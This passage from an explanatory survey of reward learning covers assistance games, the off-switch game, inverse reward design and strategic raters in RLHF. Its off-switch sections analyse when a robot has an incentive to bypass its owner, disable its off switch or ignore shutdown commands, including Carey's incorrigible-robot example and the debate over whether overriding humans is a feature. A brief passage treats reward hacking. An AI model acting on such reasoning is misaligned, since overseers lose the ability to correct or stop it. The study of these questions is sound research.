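| The person at each moment, with no influence on their development allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
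| One chosen version, such as a better-informed self | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every possible version, none of which may end up worse off than without the AI | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on engagement come closest to optimizing for the preferences a person has at each moment. Standard RLHF comes closer to optimizing for the preferences the person ends up with, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

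Using a person's initial preferences as the objective does not prevent an AI system from influencing that person either. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. An AI system that serves this ambition encourages him to pursue it, and he becomes a poet and hates it.

Adding the person's state of mind to the environment's state, as was done above with the agent's previous action, does not solve the problem. The reward could then depend on whether Bob is a believer, but somebody would still have to decide how much a believer's ratings should count. More data would not settle this, since each version of Bob supplies evidence for his own view. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a definitive answer exists, but they are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without one.

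### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Tan and colleagues object to treating preferences as the target at all. A preference ranks two options but leaves out the reasons for the ranking. People construct their preferences from values such as honesty, health and beauty, and a learner that does not know which value produced a preference may extend it to new cases in ways the person would reject.

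Some values may also be incomparable. Tan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor consider them equally good. If the options were equally good, a slightly higher income abroad would settle the choice, but the person might still have no preference. A reward function has to give each option a number, so it must rank one above the other or rate them equal.

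Adding up preferences can also fail to show what a model should do. If most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, that is evidence that they would enjoy it, but not that the model should write them. Tan and colleagues propose that the people affected by each AI system negotiate standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the system be aligned with those standards. A good assistant would leave the choice of country to the person and help them make it well.

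This proposal changes the target more than the method. Tan and colleagues point out that RLHF raters already judge answers by standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness rather than by what they personally want. Their judgements are evidence about the standard, and a developer could still fit a reward function to those judgements. But people disagree about standards too, so pooling their judgements would still be difficult.

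### The case for an approximation

The best defence of reward functions is that they can be useful without capturing everything a person values. Tan and colleagues accept them for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost, or time against comfort. A reward function is also far more compact than a list of preferences between whole courses of events, which would give little guidance in a new situation.

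There are also arguments for using one reward for many people. According to *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a designer who wants to maximise total welfare needs only the average of everyone's utilities to choose a policy. The economist John Harsanyi gave a more general argument in 1955. If each person and the AI system maximise expected utility, everyone shares the same beliefs, and the system prefers whatever everybody prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Tan and colleagues reply that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. Even if they did, Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, and comparisons may not be enough to infer the utilities.

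The approximation is safest when the system has a limited task and people can correct it. It is harder to defend for a system that acts across a person's whole life, where values conflict more sharply and the system has more opportunity to change them. Some goals cannot be expressed by any reward function, and Skalse and Abate leave open how much regret could result from replacing such a goal with the nearest expressible one.

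## Assistance games, in which human and machine act together

The methods described so far infer a reward from what people do or say and then train a machine to pursue it. An assistance game merges these two stages. A human and a robot act in the same environment and earn the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed this as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, and many researchers still call such games CIRL.

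They saw two flaws in ordinary IRL. The first is that a robot that adopts the reward of someone who wants coffee will want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have some. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize the reward the person receives. The second is that IRL assumes people behave as they would if nobody were learning from them. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone how. A good teacher would stop to explain the steps and show where the spare beans are.

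### One reward that only the human knows

The game begins by drawing a starting state and a set of reward parameters $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know. The human sees $\theta$ and the robot does not. At each step both players see the state, the human chooses an action $a^H$ and the robot an action $a^R$, and each sees what the other did. The two actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. Both players try to maximise the same total,

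$$J(\pi^H,\pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big].$$

This objective gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both of them. The objective has no explicit term for either activity.

Games in which each player has private information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player must reason about everything the other may have seen. An assistance game is easier because the only private information is $\theta$. It can be treated as a problem for a single coordinator who sees everything except $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible $\theta$. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for one agent who cannot see the whole state. Because only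 $\theta$ is hidden, the number of states in the POMDP is the number of world states times the number of possible values of $\theta$, and the robot needs to remember only the present state and its current beliefs about $\theta$.

The reduced problem can still be very hard. With two human actions and 20 possible values of $\theta$, the coordinator has about a million rules to choose from at every step. The solution also assumes the two players can agree on a strategy in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is not feasible with real people.

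The definition assumes that people know their own reward from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption and studies a robot that helps someone who is still finding out which options they like.

### Why people should teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

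Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that they prefer staples and make 90, for a total of 46.9. If the human instead makes one of each, their own items are worth only 1, but the robot infers that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. Giving up 0.02 on their own items therefore raises the total by about 4. In the best solution, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 0.446 and 0.554, whereas someone who ignored the robot would have a reason to do so only at exactly 0.5.

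Behaviour that is optimal for someone acting alone is therefore not always optimal for someone teaching a robot. IRL assumes that people behave optimally as if they were acting alone, so people who understand how an IRL system works have an incentive to violate that assumption.

The paper tested this in a simulated navigation task. For the first half of each run, a simulated human steered while the robot watched. The robot then started from a random position and steered itself. The reward was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each tied to a point on the grid, and the robot always used maximum entropy IRL. One kind of human took the best path for its own reward. The other chose the path $\tau$ that maximised

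$$\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta \;-\; \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ lists the path's feature totals, $\phi_\theta$ lists the totals the robot would expect from someone with reward weights $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets how much the human gives up in order to teach. In one example, the first human went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned about little else. The teacher visited both good areas, and the robot learned about both.

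Across 500 randomly drawn rewards, the robot had lower regret after lessons than after ordinary demonstrations, and its inferred rewards were closer to the true ones. It learned most when it assumed the human's behaviour was moderately noisy. If it assumes the behaviour is random, it can learn nothing from it, and if it assumes the behaviour is perfect, it can't distinguish between the many rewards that predict the same path. The teachers in this experiment knew exactly how the robot would interpret them, so the results show what good teaching could achieve but not how well people would teach.

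The human can also teach the robot by doing nothing. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a simulated kitchen where the human sometimes waits instead of picking up an ingredient. Waiting would be a mistake for someone cooking alone, but here picking up any ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot about the recipe.

### Acting before the reward is certain

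Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat ordinary reward learning as a special case of an assistance game, in which the robot first learns and then acts alone. They prove that when acting alone, the robot should maximise the probability-weighted average of the rewards it considers possible. It will learn nothing more, so it has no reason to be cautious or to keep its options open. In a full assistance game, the robot expects further evidence, which changes what it should do now.

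Suppose a robot in room A is 60% sure that the person wants it in B and 40% sure that they want it in A. Each step that ends in the right room is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9 as before. If the robot goes to B, the door locks behind it. After the first step, the person will say which room they want. Going to B at once is worth 6 on average. Staying in A for one step is worth 0.4 for that step and 9 afterwards, a total of 9.4. A robot that maximised the average reward as if it had nothing more to learn would go to B at once.

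The same reasoning determines when the robot should ask. If the person says nothing unless asked, an answer raises the expected total from 6 to 10 when the task continues indefinitely, but only from 0.6 to 1 when it lasts a single step. If asking interrupts the person and so reduces the total by 1, the robot should ask in the first case and guess in the second. A reward learner can also ask questions, but if it has to ask them all in a separate learning phase, it must choose them before it knows which decisions will depend on the answers.

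A robot in an assistance game also keeps learning while it works. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, and when the player removed one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Shah and others, showed that such an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning, according to Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. However, the advantages above come from considering several possible rewards and accounting for future learning, so an IRL system that did both would share them. None of them requires the human to plan around the robot. According to Laidlaw and colleagues,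 the 2020 paper also proves that finding the robot's best policy for a fixed model of the human amounts to solving an ordinary POMDP.

### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the reward removes this reason. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human. Only the human knows $U$. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

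Suppose the robot believes that $U$ is +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a human who always judges correctly | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |

Waiting is best because the human stops the robot only when the action would do harm. This holds for any beliefs the robot may have. A perfect judge turns every negative $U$ into 0, and

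$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(U,0)\big] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big).$$

The left side is the value of waiting and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The argument depends on the link between the human's choice and $U$. If someone pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of −0.2, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. A human who sometimes errs falls in between. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whatever $U$ is, waiting is worth

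$$0.6(1-e) - 0.8e = 0.6 - 1.4e,$$

which is above 0 as long as $e$ is below about 43%. A Boltzmann-rational human with $\beta = 1$ would wrongly stop a good action 27% of the time but wrongly allow a bad one only 12% of the time, because more is at stake. Waiting for this human is worth 0.34. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

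### Deference fades with uncertainty

The robot in the example tolerates a very unreliable judge because it is so unsure. Suppose it has learned more, and now gives the bad outcome a probability $p$ of less than one third. Acting at once is then better than switching off, and waiting is better still only if

$$e < \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

If $p$ is 10%, the human can be wrong up to 18% of the time before the robot does better by bypassing them. If $p$ is 1%, the limit is 2%, and if $p$ is 0.1%, the limit is 0.2%. The gain from waiting also shrinks with $p$. If the human is a perfect judge, the gain is $2p$, so when $p$ is 0.1%, a delay that lost 0.002 would cancel it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a similar penalty for sending the human a message and examines how it changes the best strategy.

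This is how the robot ought to behave if its confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where the machine is confident and wrong. A designer could make the robot wait more often by making it less confident than its evidence warrants. In their simulations, this made the robot less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They also point out that the robot in the game can learn about $U$ only from the human's decision. If it could learn in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

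*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that even with a perfectly rational human, a robot can have an incentive to disable its off switch when neither player sees everything. Suppose a robot is about to paint a room. Only the robot can see whether the paint is blue or green, only the owner knows which colour they want, and all four combinations are equally likely. The right colour is worth 3, the wrong one −1, and not painting 0. If the robot always waits for approval, the owner learns nothing about the paint and does best to say yes every time, for an average of 1. The pair does better if the robot paints at once when the paint is blue and waits when it is green. The owner then knows that waiting means green and can stop the robot if they want blue, which raises the average to 1.25. The best strategy therefore has the robot bypass its owner half the time. If the robot could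 tell the owner the colour, always waiting would be best and earn 1.5.

### A robot with the wrong model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that these incentives fail when people most need them, because a robot with an error in its reward model may have no reason to obey. In his example, a robot can take a risky action worth $2-52\theta$ or a safe one worth 1. The human knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, but the robot considers both equally likely. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot believe the risky action is worth $2+52\theta$.

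The faulty robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. A command to shut down can change its beliefs about $\theta$, but the robot prefers the risky action for both values, so it ignores the command. When $\theta$ is 1, the result is −50. This happens in 5% of cases, which is enough to make the average negative even if every other case earns the maximum of 2. The off-switch theorem does not apply because it requires the robot to consider the true reward possible. The misspecification theorems suggest that this assumption is fragile for IRL in general.

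Carey then tries some repairs. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown command, the human can first tell it to take the safe action and then shut it down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the state in which the command works, the faulty version avoids it. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when nothing is wrong with it. If the reward for shutting down instead equals what the robot expected from continuing, its behaviour depends on whether avoiding the button slightly lowers or slightly raises its reward. Carey concludes that designers should look for systems that obey as long as one small, verified module works, even if parts of the prior and reward model are wrong.

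According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers disagree about whether this tendency to override people is a bug, as Carey argues, or a feature, as Milli and colleagues argued in 2017. Milli and colleagues reasoned that people make mistakes, and proved that a robot with correct beliefs about $\theta$ loses nothing on average by departing from human orders. They also proposed a safeguard, in which the robot obeys for a fixed number of steps and then checks whether its model predicted the orders well. Carey replies that this check catches only some errors, and that the robot will still disobey when it has others. Both sides can be right, because Milli's theorem assumes a correct model and Carey's example drops that assumption. Carey's case matters more for an off switch, because a robot with a correct model seldom needs to be switched off.

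*Human Control* (2023) gives a set of conditions under which a CIRL agent will shut down when it should. The agent must be able to shut down, must be able to work out the human's private information, and must see everything else the human sees. The human must never request an unnecessary shutdown. A designer could not easily verify all of these conditions for a system that acts in the open world.

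### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for a lesson

A robot in an assistance game still needs a model of human behaviour, and that model has to include whether the person is teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example where including this determines whether people get what they want. A human and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, with the human going first. The "wide" shape needs both new blocks at the side. The "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of 20%.

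An IRL robot assumes that the human ignores it. Someone who wants the wide shape would always start at the side, and someone who wants the tall one would do so half the time. A block at the side therefore raises the probability of the wide shape only to

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times 0.5} \approx 33\%,$$

and the robot puts its own block on top. If the human starts on top instead, the robot concludes that they want the tall shape. Whatever the human does, the robot aims for the tall shape, so someone who wants the wide one cannot get it. Assuming that the human is more rational does not help, because both orders really are optimal for the tall shape.

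A human who took the robot into account and wanted the tall shape would place the first block on top, which leaves no doubt about the goal and loses no reward. A robot that expects this treats a block at the side as a sign that the human wants the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever it leads the human to signal each goal with different actions without losing reward. The time needed to find it grows only in proportion to the number of goals, human actions and robot actions.

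Some earlier work had questioned designing robots to assume that people will teach them, because such robots may be more sensitive to errors in the model. The block example shows both the advantage and the drawback of this assumption. The table gives the average total for the two blocks under the 20% prior.

| | Robot assumes the human ignores it | Robot assumes the human is teaching |
|---|---|---|
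| Human ignores the robot | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Human teaches | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The robot that expects a lesson is the better choice here only if more than half of people teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the outcome even if its model is inaccurate. This is a good reply for people who find out how the robot interprets them, but someone who doesn't know may start the tall shape at the side, leading the robot to build the wrong one.

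### Ten to the power of 400 possible houses

Until recently, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, in which a player and an assistant build a house on a Minecraft grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the player sees the house's blueprint. Each correct change to the grid adds 1 to the reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

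PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. The reward depended on the player's actions as well as the assistant's, and even sensible guesses were often wrong, so the assistant mostly learned to do nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might prevent the player from building to place the blocks itself.

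The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. The search then uses these predictions to estimate how much reward each action would lead to.

Training the assistant also requires a model of the player. Models that played to maximise reward predicted real players badly and built much too fast. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted real players well but built too slowly. A model that combined imitation with planning came closest to real players overall and generally produced the best assistants. The table shows results with this simulated player on houses not in the training data.

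| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the player | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Same, then fine-tuned to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply because people cannot easily judge a single action, such as a step to the left.

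This is strong evidence that large assistance games are now feasible, but weaker evidence that they can teach a machine human values, because every goal was an exact blueprint, the designers had a dataset of typical houses to use as the prior, and the training program could score every block. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a task in mind, and another, given the task, would judge the result. The chatbot would then have an incentive to ask clarifying questions and none to deceive the user. But someone would still have to describe the tasks, and the judge would have to recognise success, so it would remain difficult to specify a reward for goals that are hard to put into words.

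### Guarantees for repeated games

AssistanceZero comes with no proof that its policies are close to the best possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues provide the first efficient algorithms with such a guarantee, for a simpler game that the players repeat $T$ times. In each round the human sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the reward. The preference may change from round to round.

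The two players have to develop a shared code, which is difficult because even 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player allow about 30 billion pairs of policies. Each response that the assistant learns to associate with a human action gives the human another way to get what they want, but adds less when they already have good ones. The algorithms exploit these diminishing returns with methods that can guarantee about 63% ($1-1/e$) of the best possible total, minus a loss. Over $T$ rounds, the bound on the loss per round shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, so 10,000 times as many rounds reduce it about tenfold. If the players agree beforehand on how sequences of human actions correspond to assistant policies, the bound shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/2}$, and the same increase reduces it about a hundredfold.

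No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63% unless RP equals NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems computer scientists believe are hard. This limit applies to the worst case, and many games may be easier.

The guarantee also relies on two assumptions that would be hard to meet when learning human values. The human must follow a prescribed algorithm that rarely changes strategy, so that the assistant can keep up. The assistant must also see the true reward after every round, but a machine that has to infer what people want never observes that reward directly.

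## Designing rewards for agents with their own interests

The methods described so far are meant to find a person's true reward. A designer can instead choose a reward based on the behaviour it produces, and that reward need not express what anybody wants. This is useful when an agent is too limited to pursue the designer's own reward well, or when it already has its own reward and the designer can only add to it. People who give feedback also have their own interests, and may choose their answers to move the result towards what they want.

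### Better rewards for limited agents

Suppose every move between the two rooms reduces the designer's reward by 2. The reward is then −1 for moving from A to B, 1 for staying in B, 0 for staying in A and −2 for going back to A. Starting from A, the best policy is still to go to B and stay there, for a total of −1 + 9 = 8. But an agent that looks only one step ahead compares −1 with 0 and never leaves A.

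If the designer adds a bonus of 10 for moving into B, this agent goes to B and stays there, and the designer gets the full 8. An agent that plans further ahead would instead move back and forth forever to keep collecting the bonus, and its total under the designer's own reward would be about −15. The best reward to give an agent therefore depends on how the agent plans and learns.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a definition. A fitness function $F$ scores an agent's whole history $h$, and the optimal reward for that agent is the one that leads to the highest average fitness across the environments it may face:

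$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big], \quad\text{where } h \text{ is the history of the agent learning from } r.$$

In one experiment, an agent moved around a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness was the number of steps on which it was not hungry, but it could not eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, every one that beat the best reward based on hunger alone also penalised thirst, although thirst did not count towards fitness. The best penalty was small, at 0.04 per step. With some other rewards, the agent spent so much time drinking that it ate too little.

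Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that internal rewards help by making up for an agent's limits. They simulated a bird looking for worms in three dead-end corridors. The bird could see a worm only when it reached the worm's location, and it did not remember where it had already looked.

| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 |
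| Acting at random | 0.0060 |
| Rewarded for eating, and more strongly for actions it had not tried recently | 0.0745 |
| Able to remember where it had looked | 0.1153 |

In another experiment the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. At intermediate depths, a reward other than the designer's own helped. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, the designer's own reward worked best. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the designer's own reward is generally best for agents without limits. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis call the search for the reward that works best for a given agent the optimal reward problem. Their method improves the reward while the agent is running.

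IRL can therefore mislead anyone who uses it to find out what a designer wanted. The designer wanted worms, but even a perfect inference from the bird's behaviour would show a strong taste for novelty.

### A written reward as evidence

Designers also give agents the wrong reward by mistake. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat a hand-written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that the designer had certain training environments in mind and wrote a reward that works well there, so it provides little evidence about the true reward in situations that those environments did not contain.

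Let the true reward be a weighted sum of features with weights $w^*$, and let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote. If $\tilde\phi$ lists the average feature totals that a robot pursuing $\tilde w$ would accumulate in the training environment, the designer writes $\tilde w$ with probability

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, w^*\!\cdot\tilde\phi\big).$$

This is the Boltzmann model again, with written rewards as the options. The robot reverses it with Bayes' rule:

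$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior, and $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written.

Suppose a training map offers a route over dirt and a route over grass, and the designer can write a reward that leads to either. The designer prefers one route by 3. The robot does not know which route that is, or whether a square of lava is worth −10 or +10, and considers all four combinations equally likely. With $\beta = 1$, a designer who prefers dirt writes the dirt reward 95% of the time, and one who prefers grass writes it 5% of the time. When the robot receives the dirt reward, it becomes 95% sure that the designer prefers dirt. Its belief about lava stays at 50–50 because the training map had no lava, so the weight that the written reward gives lava, which may well be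 0, had no effect on behaviour there.

The robot then faces a new map where each step loses 1 point of reward and crossing one square of lava saves four steps. A robot that takes the written reward literally crosses the lava. So does a robot that maximises the average of the possible rewards, because −10 and +10 average to 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward. In the worst case, crossing loses 10 and the detour loses only 4, so the robot goes round.

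In realistic problems $\tilde Z(w)$ is very hard to compute, because it requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. One approximation uses a sample of those rewards. In another, the robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, treats that behaviour as $\beta$ expert demonstrations, and runs maximum entropy IRL on them.

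Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used simulated maps to compare robots that used inverse reward design with robots that took the designer's reward formula literally. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. In the hardest tests, the robots had no lava detector, only 50 sensor readings for each square. The simulated designer intended rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and did not consider lava. A linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of the three known terrains converted sensor readings into rewards, so the reward for lava was arbitrary. The robots using inverse reward design drove into lava in a smaller share of runs than the literal ones. Both kinds did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it could mislabel lava as a target.

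The same method helped against a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but during the test one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The cautious robot went to the real target, where the readings still matched.

Worst-case planning also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold that no training map contained. It also needs a reference point, because a reward is good or bad only relative to something else. Scoring average behaviour in the training environment as zero worked best in these tests, probably because the test maps were so similar. The method can also fail if the prior excludes the true reward or if designers make systematic errors. No real designers took part in the tests.

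Later work relaxes some of the requirements. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward need not be one the designer could have written, so a simple written reward can be evidence about a complicated true one. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment instead of one that works in all of them. If the designer's errors are independent, the robot can multiply the evidence from each reward, so two rewards that are each 20-to-1 evidence of a preference for dirt are together 400-to-1 evidence. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies similar caution by training a policy against a set of plausible rewards that correlate well enough with the true one.

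### Paying an agent that wants something else

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, depends on the actions of another, the agent, who has different interests. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, study a version in which the principal cannot control the agent but can offer it rewards. In their example, a child goes to the park after school, and the parents offer treats for coming home.

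The principal moves first and has to predict the response, so one optimisation problem contains another. Let $J_{\text{prin}}$ be the principal's expected total and $J_{\text{own}+b}$ the agent's expected total from its own reward plus a bonus $b(s,a)$. In the form that Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, use, the problem is

$$\max_{b\,\ge\,0}\; J_{\text{prin}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}J_{\text{own}+b}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{s,a}b(s,a)\le C,$$

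where $C$ is the budget. If several policies are equally good for the agent, it picks the one the principal likes best.

Suppose the principal has the original two-room reward, with no penalty for moving, and so wants the agent in B. The agent gets 0.5 for each step that ends in A and nothing for each step that ends in B. The agent is equally likely to start in either room, and the discount factor is 0.9.

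| Budget | Best bonus | What the agent does | Principal's average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | Goes to A and stays | 0 |
| 0.5 up to 0.556 | 0.5 for "stay" in B | Stays where it starts | 5 |
| 0.556 or more | 0.556 for "stay" in B | Goes to B and stays | 10 |

An agent that starts in A needs a larger bonus because its first payment arrives one step late. With a bonus of 0.556, its discounted payments add up to 5, which is what it would have earned by staying in A. Ben-Porat and colleagues use a similar fact in one of their algorithms, where an efficient bonus leaves the agent no better off than it would be without one. The problem is awkward to solve because, as the table shows, a tiny change in the bonus can double the principal's total or make no difference.

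Larger problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all of them quickly. A principal whose budget is too small to reward better behaviour everywhere has to pick the most valuable combination that fits, which computer scientists call the knapsack problem. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, show that a linear programme can solve the problem if the principal has already chosen the policy and knows the agent's reward. Ben-Porat and colleagues give fast approximations for two classes of problem. When the possible states branch like a tree, their algorithm does at least as well as the best bonus within the budget if it is allowed to overspend by a small percentage. When nothing is random and the task has a fixed length, another algorithm comes close to the best result with slight overspending.

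If the principal does not know the agent's reward, IRL alone cannot determine the bonus. An agent that gains 0.05 per step in A behaves the same as one that gains 0.5, but a bonus of 0.056 is enough to change the first agent's behavior, while the second needs 0.556. Positive scaling of the reward did not matter when the learner only had to rank policies, but it matters here because the bonus is in fixed units. Potential shaping still does not matter, because adding a bonus to a shaped reward gives a shaped version of the original reward plus the bonus.

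Zhang and Parkes resolve the ambiguity by experiment. Their algorithm picks a reward that fits the agent's behaviour, tests the bonus that would be best if that guess were right, and records the response. If an agent in A turns down a bonus of 0.4 for staying in B, A must be worth at least 0.36 more per step to it than B. If it accepts 0.6, A is worth at most 0.54 more. In simulations of the child's walk home, the best version of the algorithm needed fewer than seven rounds on average. The method assumes that the agent responds to each offer without thinking about later ones. An agent that understood the procedure could turn down 0.6 in the hope of a better offer, and Zhang and Parkes leave such agents to future work.

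The principal may also be unable to see what the agent does. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on the standard economic model of this case, in which the principal can pay only for outcomes. Suppose the agent gets through a sticking door 80% of the time with effort and 20% of the time without it. The effort costs the agent 0.3. A payment of $p$ for success makes the effort worthwhile if $0.8p - 0.3 \ge 0.2p$, so $p$ must be at least 0.5. At $p = 0.5$, the principal pays 0.4 on average, which is 0.1 more than the effort costs the agent.

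Incentives can make an agent useful without correcting its goals, but the agent goes back to its earlier behavior when the incentives stop. Incentive design also requires the principal to know its own reward, which is the knowledge reward learning is supposed to provide.

### Raters who shade their answers

In RLHF, the raters who supply the data may care about the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that they can act strategically once they understand how a developer combines their answers, which makes data collection a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people with private interests.

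*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters. The first values a balanced answer at 0.5 and a one-sided answer at 0.75. The second values them at 0.5 and 0. If both are honest, the balanced answer wins with a total value of 1 to 0.75. But if the first rater acts as if the balanced answer were worth 0, the one-sided answer wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, the first rater can do this by choosing the one-sided answer 68% of the time instead of 56%. That rater gains 0.25, but the average value to the two raters falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

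A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the result of one of them almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about.

However, with $k$ raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best average reward, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. If it follows one rater and the others want something else, only that rater benefits.

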